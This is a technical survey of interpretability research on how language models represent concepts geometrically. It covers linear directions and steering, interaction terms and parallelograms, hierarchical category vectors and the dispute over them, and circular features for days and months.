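Park and colleagues tested the account on LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta with 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, each with 4 to 63 word pairs. The concepts included plurals, verb endings, male to female, country to capital and four pairs of languages. For each word pair, they computed the concept's direction from the other pairs and checked how well it matched the difference between the two words' vectors. The match was much better than for random word pairs in every concept except "thing to part", as in "bus" and "seats".

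The directions also worked as probes. A direction computed from French and Spanish word pairs distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male-to-female direction did not. This is good evidence for the account because the passages were not used to compute the direction and were not translations of one another.

The researchers tested steering on 15 prompts, such as "Long live the", after which "king" was the most likely next word. Adding the intervention direction for male to female raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". When the direction was added strongly enough, "queen" became the most likely word after "Long live the". At the highest strength, "woman" was the most likely word after "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a".

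This result is less impressive than it looks because it follows from simple arithmetic. Adding αv to the final activation changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by α v · (u(queen) − u(king)), where u(queen) and u(king) are the unembedding vectors of the two words. The expression doesn't include the activation itself, so the change is the same in every context. At earlier layers, a direction isn't guaranteed to have a constant effect on log-odds.

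Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, and Park and colleagues took this as support for that inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that directions are nearly perpendicular practically everywhere, even where they should not be. High dimension alone can make directions nearly perpendicular, and Lee and colleagues note that whitening, the rescaling that the inverse covariance performs, can also have this effect.

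The exceptions could be more informative. Verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with most language pairs, perhaps because German capitalises all nouns. But some overlap would arise even if the word vectors were random, because concepts can share words. For example, "accept" is the starting point for both "accepts" and "accepted". If the vectors for these three words were random and equally long, the difference vectors from "accept" to the other two would be about 60 degrees apart.

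The ordinary dot product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. It did worse on some concepts, such as the change from a common word to a rarer synonym. In Google's Gemma-2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning but the ordinary dot product didn't, possibly because Gemma uses the same vectors for its input embeddings and its unembedding.

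### Why training might produce linear directions

The training objective doesn't determine ordinary angles, but the training process might favour some over others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory of how this could happen, which also explains why concepts should have directions at all. In its simplified picture, language consists of hidden yes-or-no concepts, and every combination of values has its own token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

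One part of the theory rests on the assumption that the model has learned the same odds of female to male in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts are. Under this assumption, "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with the activation for each of these contexts, so the two differences are identical within the space that these activations span. The assumption holds if all concepts are independent, but Jiang and colleagues consider it too strict for real language, where the odds that a ruler is female may differ from the odds that a nurse is.

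The other part concerns contexts that determine the next word's gender. If the next word must be female, "king" and "man" should have probability zero. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the logit differences between "queen" and "king" and between "woman" and "man". Many directions would achieve this, but in problems like this gradient descent is known to approach the one that separates male and female contexts by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, which are the same for both pairs of words, so the vector differences for the two pairs become parallel.

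Jiang and colleagues prove this for a small part of the training problem. The proof assumes an exponential loss, a single context vector for each value of the concept with every other concept left open, and context vectors that stay fixed during training. If the context vectors change too, and all the context and unembedding vectors start out perpendicular and equally long, the differences between context vectors become parallel to the differences between unembedding vectors. Random starting points in many dimensions roughly satisfy this condition. The measurement and intervention directions would then coincide in ordinary geometry, which might explain why ordinary angles work fairly well in LLaMA-2.

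In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine was at least 0.97 within two groups, differences between unembedding vectors and differences between contexts, and also between the groups. The evidence from LLaMA-2 is weaker. The average difference between its activations for French and Spanish sentences from books was closer to the French-to-Spanish unembedding direction than to the directions for unrelated concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

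The theory also suggests that a direction could come to depend on context if a model is trained on too few kinds of context. In an illustration with three concepts, such a model's direction for the second concept changed with the value of the first. Training on more kinds of context removed this dependence. In the simulations, training did not have to cover every possible context, but nobody knows how much coverage is enough for a real model.

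### Concepts without word pairs, and earlier layers

Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, point out that many concepts have no suitable word pairs. For example, no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. A word pair can also represent several concepts at once. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter, and rank in a pack of cards. Tokens also don't always match whole words. "Princess" is two tokens in LLaMA-2, so it has no unembedding vector of its own, and the token for the French word "bas" also occurs in "basalt" and "basin".

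Other concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extend the account to features like "is an animal" and find that levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular.

The restriction to the final layer matters more for steering, which tends to work best in the middle layers. The layers after a middle layer transform its activation nonlinearly, so the logits can't be written as dot products between that activation and a fixed set of vectors. Park and colleagues leave earlier layers to future work. At those layers, the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the activation can replace the unembedding vectors, but it only describes the effect of small changes around one activation.

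Nguyen and Leng estimate directions from activations instead of word pairs, using a method called SAND (Sum of Activation-base Normalized Differences). Like CAA, SAND starts from the differences in activations between paired prompts, but it divides each difference by its length before adding them, so every pair has equal weight. For example, if two pairs give the differences (4, 0) and (0, 1), the mean difference points along (4, 1), mostly in the direction of the first pair, but SAND gives (1, 1).

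Nguyen and Leng justify SAND by assuming that the differences, scaled to length 1, follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on a sphere. The density at x is proportional to exp(κ μ · x), where μ is the concept's true direction and κ measures how tightly the differences cluster around it. The best estimate of μ is the sum of these differences, rescaled to length 1. This estimate doesn't depend on κ, so SAND returns a direction even if the differences hardly agree. SAND can be used at any layer, but only because it assumes a single underlying direction. If the differences formed two clusters, one for each context, SAND would still average them into one direction.

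A second version of SAND measures the length of each difference using the covariance of the unembedding vectors. In experiments on truthfulness and utility with LLaMA-2 models, the two versions and the mean difference gave very similar directions, even with six examples. The choice of geometry therefore mattered little here, possibly because the models' unembedding vectors vary by similar amounts in most directions.

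SAND also did better than PCA on TruthfulQA, a test with tempting false answers, where an existing method for reading truthfulness from activations averaged 62.3% with SAND and 60.7% with PCA. Nguyen and Leng did not include the mean difference in this comparison, so the scores don't show whether SAND improves on it. In a steering test, the PCA directions for gender and capitalisation moved the output the wrong way, but PCA doesn't determine the sign of a direction, so reversing them might have fixed this.

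### A family of hypotheses

Because of this dependence on coordinates, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that any claim about linear representation is incomplete until it specifies which changes of coordinates count as redescribing the same representation. Different specifications give different hypotheses, even if researchers use the same name for them.

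Suppose every activation h becomes Ah + t, where A is an invertible matrix and t is a fixed vector. A mean difference v becomes Av, since t cancels. A probe vector w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to keep its readings the same, up to a constant that its threshold can absorb. Both are lists of d numbers, but Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into displacements works for every A, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. An inner product supplies a rule, and the causal inner product is one example. Researchers who steer with a probe's own vector use the ordinary dot product as their rule, usually without saying so.

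The set of allowed changes is the "group" in the paper's title. A larger group leaves fewer properties that can belong to the representation:

| Allowed changes | Properties that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Whether differences are parallel; the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Also angles between directions, and the directions of greatest variance relative to the data |
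| Rotations and reflections, plus a shift | Also lengths, distances and the size of a steering vector |

Computing a mean difference requires no inner product, but the usual evidence about it depends on one. For example, the cosine between the validity and truth directions in the previous section uses the ordinary Euclidean inner product. Measuring the truth direction's effect on judgements of validity requires no inner product, as long as the vector and the activations are in the same coordinates.

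Yao and colleagues propose that researchers specify the group of coordinate changes, the kind of object (such as a displacement, a probe or a subspace), the procedure that produces it, and the claim about it. When the coordinates change, the object must change to match, and the truth of the claim must stay the same. One of their examples is a 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which used the same mean difference in two ways. Adding it to activations used both its length and its direction, while removing the component of the activations along it used only its direction. Both interventions worked, and the study presented them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues consider this conclusion stronger than either experiment justifies.

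Researchers can't always choose a small group, because the architecture may allow changes that leave the model's behaviour the same. Attention compares positions through dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In the basic design, multiplying all queries in one attention head by an invertible matrix and all keys by the inverse of its transpose changes the cosines between keys but not the output. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to decide which stored keys to discard, so it could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. This change doesn't affect the residual stream, where most concept directions come from.

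One objection is that this only relabels assumptions researchers already make. Yao and colleagues reply that naming the assumptions can sharpen a dispute. For example, the dispute over perpendicular concepts in LLaMA-2 becomes one about which inner product supports the claim. Another objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about the model people use. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that researchers should then check whether the angles are stable across training runs before drawing general conclusions, which they rarely do. The objection seems right for someone who only wants to steer one model, because they can find the best direction and strength for that model by experiment.

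## How features combine: parallelograms, prisms and simplices

Testing whether four concept centroids form a parallelogram doesn't require choosing an inner product, because whether two differences between centroids are parallel doesn't depend on the coordinates. If the centroids do form a parallelogram, the two features are additive, meaning each moves the activation by the same vector whether or not the other is present.

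### Two features and four centroids

Suppose that texts can have a feature A, a feature B, both or neither. Averaging the activations for each kind of text gives four centroids:

- neither: m₀₀ = base
- A only: m₁₀ = base + a
- B only: m₀₁ = base + b
- both: m₁₁ = base + a + b + i

The vector a is the change that A makes on its own, and b is the change that B makes on its own. The interaction term i is the part of the last centroid that a and b don't account for:

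i = m₁₁ − m₁₀ − m₀₁ + m₀₀.

The per-context difference for A is the centroid with A minus the centroid without A, while B stays the same. This difference is a in texts without B and a + i in texts with B. The two differences are equal exactly when i is zero, and the four centroids then form a parallelogram with sides a and b.

Suppose the centroids, in the order of the list, are (0, 0, 0), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 2). The fourth corner of a parallelogram would be (2, 2, 0), so the interaction term is (1, 2, 2) − (2, 2, 0) = (−1, 0, 2). The difference for A is (2, 0, 0) without B and (1, 2, 2) − (0, 2, 0) = (1, 0, 2) with B. The cosine of the angle between these two vectors is 2 / (2·√5) = 0.45, so the angle is 63 degrees. If all four kinds of text are equally common, the pooled mean difference for A is the average of the two vectors, (1.5, 0, 1).

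We should expect interaction terms in language. "Hot" changes the meaning of "soup" in much the same way as it changes "coffee", but "hot dog" names a food rather than a dog that is hot.

### More than two features

*Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any number of features with any number of values. The base is now the average of all the centroids, instead of the centroid with neither feature. The part for a value of one feature is the average of the centroids with that value, minus the base. The interaction of two values is the average of the centroids with both values, minus the base and the parts for the two values. Interactions of three or more features follow the same pattern. Statisticians use this decomposition in the analysis of variance.

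In the example, the base is (0.75, 1, 0.5), the part for A is (0.75, 0, 0.5), the part for B is (−0.25, 1, 0.5) and the interaction is (−0.25, 0, 0.5). These add up to the centroid for both features, (1, 2, 2). The interaction is a quarter of the earlier i, so one is zero exactly when the other is. For "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", both are zero exactly when "king" minus "man" plus "woman" equals "queen".

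Any set of centroids has such a decomposition, so its existence isn't a finding about a model. The question is which terms are zero or small, because this determines the shape:

| Features | Centroids | Shape without interactions | Dimensions | Dimensions with all interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes/no features | 4 | Parallelogram | 2 | 3 |
| One yes/no feature, one with three values | 6 | Triangular prism | 3 | 5 |
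| Three yes/no features | 8 | Parallelepiped (a slanted box) | 3 | 7 |
| Six colours, six shapes | 36 | Product of two simplices | 10 | 35 |

A simplex is the shape that k points form when they span k − 1 dimensions, the most they can. Three points form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. Features with n₁, n₂, … values need (n₁ − 1) + (n₂ − 1) + … dimensions if their effects only add. If their effects also interact in every combination, they can take up n₁·n₂·… − 1 dimensions, and the centroids for the combinations of values then usually form a simplex.

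Some interactions can be zero while others are not. Suppose A and B don't interact with each other, but both interact with a third feature, C. For each value of C, the four centroids form a parallelogram, but its sides aren't parallel to the corresponding sides of the parallelograms for other values of C. In the earlier example of news reports and poems, C is the genre. A and B add within each genre, but their directions differ between genres.

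### Interactions and next-word odds

At the final layer, the interaction term adds i · (u(y) − u(y′)) to the log-odds of one next word y over another, y′. If this amount is zero, feature A multiplies the odds of y over y′ by the same factor whether or not B is present.

Suppose the four points in the example are final activations. For two words y and y′ with u(y) − u(y′) = (1, 0, 0), the log-odds are 0 with neither feature, 2 with only A, 0 with only B and 1 with both. A therefore multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4 without B and by e ≈ 2.7 with B. For another pair with u(y) − u(y′) = (2, 0, 1), the log-odds are 0, 4, 0 and 4, so A adds 4 with or without B. The log-odds can therefore be additive for some pairs of words even though the four points don't form a parallelogram.

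Trager and colleagues prove that this correspondence holds in both directions. If the log-odds are additive for enough words that the differences between their unembedding vectors span the whole space, the interaction term must be zero. The final activations then form a parallelogram exactly when each feature of the text multiplies the odds of next words by its own factor. The phrase "hot dog" violates this condition because it makes "mustard" likely to appear soon after, though neither "hot" nor "dog" alone raises the odds of "mustard" much.

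Similarly, the unembedding vectors of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" form a parallelogram if the gender and the language of the next word are independent in a set of contexts whose activations span the space. Like the causal inner product, these results apply only to the final layer, and they assume that the model has learned the true probabilities.

To see how training affects the interaction terms, Trager and colleagues trained a small transformer with 2.7 million parameters to predict a third number from two others, each between 1 and 10. They generated the data so that the two given numbers were independent once the third was known, which should make the activations additive in the directions that affect the output. The trained model's activations were additive in those directions, but they were already roughly additive before training, because a random transformer treats two separate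 tokens almost additively. When the researchers scrambled the pairs so that the underlying features no longer matched the tokens, additivity was absent at the start and appeared during training. When the two numbers were not independent given the third, training destroyed the initial additivity. So when each feature has its own token, additive activations aren't evidence of learning unless the researcher also checks an untrained model.

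### Single words and distractor directions

The vectors of four words rarely form a good parallelogram. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched the SAE entries for Gemma-2-2B for "crystals", their term for parallelograms and for trapezoids, in which two sides are parallel but differ in length. They computed the differences between pairs of vectors and clustered them. If the relation between a country and its capital has one direction, the differences for all countries should fall in the same cluster, but the first search found mostly noise.

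They then examined the model's early activations for words with known relations. These groups of four were also usually far from parallelograms or trapezoids, partly because the direction of greatest variance in the activations mainly represented word length. Austria and Vienna have 7 and 6 letters, while Switzerland and Bern have 11 and 4, so going from country to capital shortens the word by 1 letter in the first case and by 7 in the second. Even if the model represented "capital of" by the same vector for both countries, these four words would have an interaction term along the length direction.

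Li and colleagues call such directions distractors. They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis, keeping the directions in which differences varied a lot between relations and little within a relation. The parallelograms and trapezoids improved a lot. Part of the improvement follows from the method itself, which selects a projection in which differences for the same relation agree. Testing on word pairs not used to fit the projection would be fairer.

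Distractors such as word length matter less for centroids than for single words. The average lengths of many country names and many capital names differ by a fixed amount, which a few long names hardly change. Four centroids can therefore form a good parallelogram even when four single words form a poor one.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, derived their projections from the model's own weights. Some attention heads, the separate units that make up attention, copy text word for word, while others copy the meaning of a whole word. The researchers used the weights of each group to build a matrix that extracts the information those heads carry. They called the matrix for spelling the token lens and the one for meaning the concept lens.

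They placed each country and capital after "She travelled to", recorded Llama-2-7B's activation at the word's last token, and tested analogies such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus another country. They counted an answer as correct if the word nearest the result was the right capital. The best accuracy with ordinary activations was about 50%. With the concept lens, accuracy was comparable to the model's own when prompted with the same task. For word forms such as "code" and "coding", the token lens raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%.

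This is better evidence than the crystals, because the projections come from weights that the model uses for another purpose. It also suggests that a word's activation contains several sets of features, and that spelling can hide regularities in meaning. But finding the nearest word is an easier test to pass than forming a parallelogram, because the result only has to be closer to the right capital than to any other candidate. The test can therefore miss a sizeable interaction term.

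### Thirty-six coloured shapes

Images allow a cleaner test, since researchers can generate every combination of features. In *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models*, Savietto, Campbell and colleagues (2026) tested three open vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, InternVL2.5 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on images of objects in six colours and six shapes. These models convert an image into a sequence of vectors and pass them to a language model along with the text. For each of the 36 combinations, such as "red square", the researchers averaged the image vectors over many positions of the object, subtracted the overall average and scaled the result to length 1.

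The cosine between two of these vectors depended on whether the objects shared a colour, a shape or neither, but which colour or shape they shared made little difference. In Gemma, the three groups of cosines didn't overlap. This is what we would expect if each vector were the sum of a colour part and a shape part.

However, it doesn't rule out interaction terms. If the parts for colour and shape are equally long and perpendicular, two objects of the same colour have a cosine of about 0.5. Adding an interaction term of the same length to every vector, in a direction unrelated to all the others, lowers this to about 0.33, but the three groups would still be separate. The length of the interaction terms would be a more direct measure.

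In their steering experiments, Savietto and colleagues replaced the component of each image vector along one concept with an equally long component along another. They made colour vectors from synthetic images of single shapes and tested them on 60 photographs, for example by trying to make the model describe a red rose as blue. The centroid vectors succeeded in 85 to 96% of attempts, depending on the model. Their success on flowers and other objects is further evidence that the direction for a colour is roughly constant across objects.

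Swapping a whole combination, such as "red square" for "blue triangle", was harder. To succeed, a swap had to make the model report the new object and stop reporting the old one, while leaving a third object in the image unaffected. Centroid vectors succeeded in 78% of attempts with Qwen, 36% with InternVL and 75% with Gemma. Vectors from trained probes almost never worked. When the researchers kept only the ten leading directions of the 36 probe vectors, the number that additivity allows, success rose to 44%, 47% and 18% respectively.

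Savietto and colleagues interpret the centroids' success as evidence that the models combine colour and shape additively. But the centroid for "blue triangle" came from images of blue triangles, so it already contains any interaction term. A stronger test would construct the vector from images of other blue objects and of triangles in other colours.

Additivity also has a cost. The parallelogram condition for two colours and two shapes is

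m(red square) + m(green circle) = m(red circle) + m(green square).

If a model added up the vectors for all the objects in a scene, it couldn't tell these two scenes apart without an interaction term. Models can avoid this problem because they have a separate vector for each part of the image, but they make related mistakes. In one test, models had to say whether an image of up to 40 objects contained a particular one, such as a purple heart. Purple stars and blue hearts made them miss purple hearts that were there and report ones that weren't. Accuracy fell as the cosine similarity between the target's vector and that of the most similar other object rose. Over groups of trials with similar cosines, the correlation was between −0.90 and −0.97 when the target was present and between −0.69 and −0.88 when it was absent.

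### Categories as simplices and levels as right angles

Any colour can combine with any shape, but categories such as mammal, bird and fish exclude one another, and all belong to the category animal. Park and colleagues extend the causal inner product to such categories in their paper on categorical and hierarchical concepts. They require that adding the vector for "animal" to the final activation makes animal words more likely without changing their probabilities relative to one another. Otherwise the vector would represent a mixture of "animal" and, say, "mammal".

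Adding the "animal" vector to an activation should not change the odds of "dog" over "cat", or of any animal word over another, so the vector must have the same dot product with every animal word's vector. After a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word's vector is zero. The dot product shared by the animal words gives the "animal" vector a natural length, so we can subtract one category's vector from another's.

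Here is an example in coordinates where the causal inner product is the ordinary dot product. Let all mammal words be at (1, 1, 0), all bird words at (1, −1, 0) and all plant words at (0, 0, 1). The vector for "animal" is then (1, 0, 0), which has a dot product of 1 with mammals and birds and 0 with plants. The vector for "mammal" is (1, 1, 0), which has a dot product of 2 with mammals and 0 with everything else, and the vector for "bird" is (1, −1, 0). Several right angles follow:

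- "Mammal" minus "animal" is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to "animal".
- "Bird" minus "mammal" is (0, −2, 0), which is also perpendicular to "animal".
- "Bird" minus "mammal" is perpendicular to "animal" minus "plant", which is (1, 0, −1).

Park and colleagues prove that these relations hold in general if perfect vectors of this kind exist. A subcategory's vector is then its parent's vector plus a perpendicular offset.

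The theory also predicts that the vectors for k categories form a simplex if contexts can produce any combination of probabilities for those categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) give this condition in *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a poster on the same work. If the vectors for mammals, birds, reptiles and fish formed a parallelogram instead, with "mammal" minus "bird" equal to "reptile" minus "fish", the log-odds of mammals over birds would equal those of reptiles over fish in every context. The model then couldn't make mammals more likely than birds without also making reptiles more likely than fish.

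Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3. They took over 900 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific, and estimated a vector for each from the unembedding vectors of its words. The angles and shapes largely matched the predictions.

### Do meaningless categories give the same result?

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that these matches are almost inevitable. They ran the same code on groups of emotion words and on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. They report finding the same right angles or simplices in each case as for the animal categories.

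The objection seems decisive for simplices. Four random points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which practically never happens in the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B. More generally, points with no special relation to each other form a simplex. A parallelogram is much more informative, because random points almost never form one.

The right angles can appear even when the categories are meaningless. Golechha and colleagues give the example of six letters with perpendicular vectors of equal length, as whitening would produce if the model had at least as many dimensions as tokens. They call a, b and c "bleggs" and the other three "rubes", and treat each of a, b and c as a subcategory of "blegg". If the letter vectors have length 1 and the vector for "blegg" is the average of its three letters, its dot product with a is 1/3, and so is its dot product with itself. The offset from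 "blegg" to a is therefore perpendicular to "blegg". (The post uses the sum instead of the average, which doesn't give this right angle. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' theory requires.) The same calculation works for any subgroup of perpendicular word vectors of equal length.

The right angle in this example depends on the parent's vector being an average that includes the child's own words. High dimension alone wouldn't produce it. If parent and child were unrelated, perpendicular vectors of equal length, the offset from parent to child would be at 135 degrees to the parent.

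Kiho Park, the first author of the disputed paper, replied with new experiments that distinguish these explanations. His reply seems to concern an earlier and shorter version of the objection, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. The table gives his results for the angle between a parent and the offset to its child:

| Comparison | Parent and child share words? | Perpendicular? |
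|---|---|---|
| Real categories | Yes | Yes |
| Real child with a random parent | No | No |
| Shuffled words, with the child's words still in the parent's list | Yes | Yes |
| Shuffled words, with split data for the estimates | Less | No |
| Real categories, with split data for the estimates | Less | Yes |

The third row supports a large part of the objection. "Dog", "sandwich" and "running" can serve as the child of a list that also contains "France", "scientist" and "diamond". But the last two rows show a difference between real and shuffled categories. When parent and child vectors come from different samples of words, they form a right angle only if mammals outside the parent's sample have about the same dot product with the "animal" vector as the animals in the sample. Real categories apparently meet this condition, though there is no reason to expect random groups of words to meet it.

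Park also recalculated the example of sadness and joy. Golechha and colleagues had found it suspicious that these opposites looked perpendicular, since one would expect a negative cosine. According to Park, their plot didn't contain an estimated vector for joy. When he estimated both vectors, the cosine between them was 0.22. The cosine between "sadness" and "sadness" minus "joy" was 0.68, so neither pair is perpendicular.

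A positive cosine between opposites isn't a problem in itself. In the example above, the vectors for "mammal" and "bird" are perpendicular, but their offsets from "animal" point in exactly opposite directions. The vectors for joy and sadness could likewise share a component for emotion. Researchers can steer either way along the difference between the two vectors, although Golechha and colleagues worry that a geometry without negative cosines would rule out steering in both directions.

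### Hierarchies from word counts

If the right angles are real, they still need an explanation. In Park and colleagues' account, the function of the right angles is to let the model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives a very similar geometry from the simpler fact that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy also tend to occur close together in texts.

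Their theory concerns word2vec, the small network behind the "king" and "queen" analogy. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur within a few words of each other. The dot product of their word2vec vectors is approximately

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

which is zero if the two words occur together only as often as chance predicts, and positive if they do so more often. Nava and Wyart assume that M depends only on the number of steps between the words in the hierarchy, and that it is positive and falls with distance. On average, real text fits this well. In their main example, a tree of organisms, the fitted formula is 1.967·e^(−1.235d) for words d steps apart. This gives 0.57 for "bird" and "animal", 0.17 for "bird" and "fish", and 0.01 for "bird" and "tree".

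Nava and Wyart prove that in a regular tree, the principal components of the word vectors follow the branches from coarse to fine. The first component has the same sign for all words. The second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

The broad split between plants and animals comes first because words on the same side have fairly large dot products and words on opposite sides have tiny ones, so the two groups are far apart compared with their internal spread. Birds and fish are on opposite sides of a finer split but often occur together, which brings them closer. With the fitted formula, the variance is about 2.7 along the split between plants and animals and 1.8 along each of the finer ones.

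Nava and Wyart tested this on many trees of 15 words from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each starting word. The leading components of word2vec vectors agreed with the formula's predictions much better than they did when the words were shuffled. The unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B also agreed with the predictions, with or without whitening. These tests use the vectors of single words, so they avoid the problem of parents and children sharing words.

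Nava and Wyart also measured the angle between parent vectors and offsets. It was close to 90 degrees both in Gemma and in vectors constructed from the formula alone, though not exactly 90 even without noise. When they shuffled the parents, the angles were clearly different. This comparison is less conclusive because the parent and child vectors are estimated from overlapping words. Following Park and colleagues' method, Nava and Wyart estimated each category's vector from an independently chosen 70% of its words, so about 70% of the child's chosen words should also be in the parent's sample. This overlap alone pushes the angle toward 90 degrees. Using separate words for parent and child would remove the effect.

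The derivation supports Park and colleagues' claim that hierarchical geometry exists but weakens their explanation of it. Word2vec does not need to change "bird" to "fish" while preserving "animal", yet its vectors have nearly the same structure. Parallelograms may have a similar origin. Korchinski and colleagues, whom Nava and Wyart cite, derived them from the assumption that attributes such as gender control which words occur together. Language models may still use these regularities after learning them.

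The theory doesn't cover ambiguous words, how a transformer learns, or the middle layers, where a category can have members longer than one token. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Babe Ruth and "baseball player", which Park and colleagues' method can't handle. The paper studies such cases across the middle layers, using linear maps from a member's activation to its category's activation. A linear map is more flexible than a fixed offset because the shift from member to category can depend on the member.

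## Concepts that lie on curves or in regions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found that several language models place the days of the week around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The step from one day to the next points in a different direction each time, so no single direction can represent "one day later". The days exclude one another, as mammals, birds and fish do, so their centroids could have formed a simplex in six dimensions instead.

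### Finding the circle

Engels and colleagues took SAEs for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and grouped dictionary entries whose directions had high cosine similarity. They reconstructed activations from one group at a time and plotted the principal components. In GPT-2, one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, they found circles for days and months.

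The circle usually appeared in the second and third components. The first component represented a kind of intensity, which also determined the circle's radius, so the shape was closer to a cone.

Points that spread over a plane may still come from two separate one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits its coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

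- They are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of place names might be.
- They are never active together, as with a feature for dog breeds that gives every breed its own axis.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift does this. Real data rarely meet either condition exactly, so the paper measures how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, measured as the number of bits that one part gives about the other. The mixture index is the largest share of points that any projection puts close to zero. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the two parts shared at least 0.95 bits at every rotation, and no projection put more than 47.5% of the points close to zero. The days ranked 9th of 1,000 groups on a combination of the two measures. These measures are purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge,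 and don't show whether the model uses the feature.

### Straight lines and tangents

Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). Neighbouring days are 51.4 degrees apart. Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78), Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43).

The midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is only 0.22 from the centre and 0.81 from the nearest days, Tuesday and Wednesday. Adding half of the difference from Monday to Thursday to Monday therefore gives a point near the centre rather than a day between them.

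The displacement from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). The other six "next day" displacements have the same length, 0.87, but each is rotated 51.4 degrees from the one before. The seven displacements lead from Monday back to Monday, so their average is zero and gives no direction for "next day". Using one day's displacement for every day also fails. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday displacement to Friday gives (−1.28, 0.35), which is closest to Thursday, not Saturday.

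Each day still has a mean-difference direction. Monday minus the average of the other six days is (1.17, 0), which points from the centre toward Monday. A probe along (1, 0) gives 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 separates Monday from every other day. The linear representation hypothesis can therefore hold for "is Monday" but fail for "is one day later" on the same seven points.

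On a curve, the tangent direction at each point replaces the single direction. The tangent is the direction the curve runs at that point, defined as the limit of the direction to a second point on the curve as the second point moves closer. At angle θ on the circle, the point is (cos θ, sin θ) and the tangent is (−sin θ, cos θ). The tangent is (0, 1) at Monday and (−0.78, 0.62) at Tuesday. A tangent describes the curve well only near the point where it is taken. A step of 0.87 along Monday's tangent ends at (1, 0.87), well outside the circle at a radius of 1.32.

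### Does the model use the circle?

Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the weekday questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, although its activations also contain circles for weekdays and months. A circle in the activations therefore doesn't mean the model can calculate with it.

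The researchers then intervened at the token for the day. They trained a linear probe to map the activation's five leading components to the day's position on a circle. They used the probe to move the activation to another day's position, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the logits toward the answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. In Mistral, they also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and the answers suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day.

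Engels and colleagues repeated the intervention with the plane they had found through the SAE. It was slightly less effective at layer 8, where it changed the logit difference between the old and new answers to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe. But it transferred better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32. The layer-8 probe gave 0.03 there, so the new answer no longer had the higher logit. The SAE's plane therefore appears to be less specific to one layer.

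These experiments are good evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but they don't show that the model adds two days by rotating around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B doesn't add this way. For "six months after August", the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 in a representation of ordinary numbers, then converts 14 to February.

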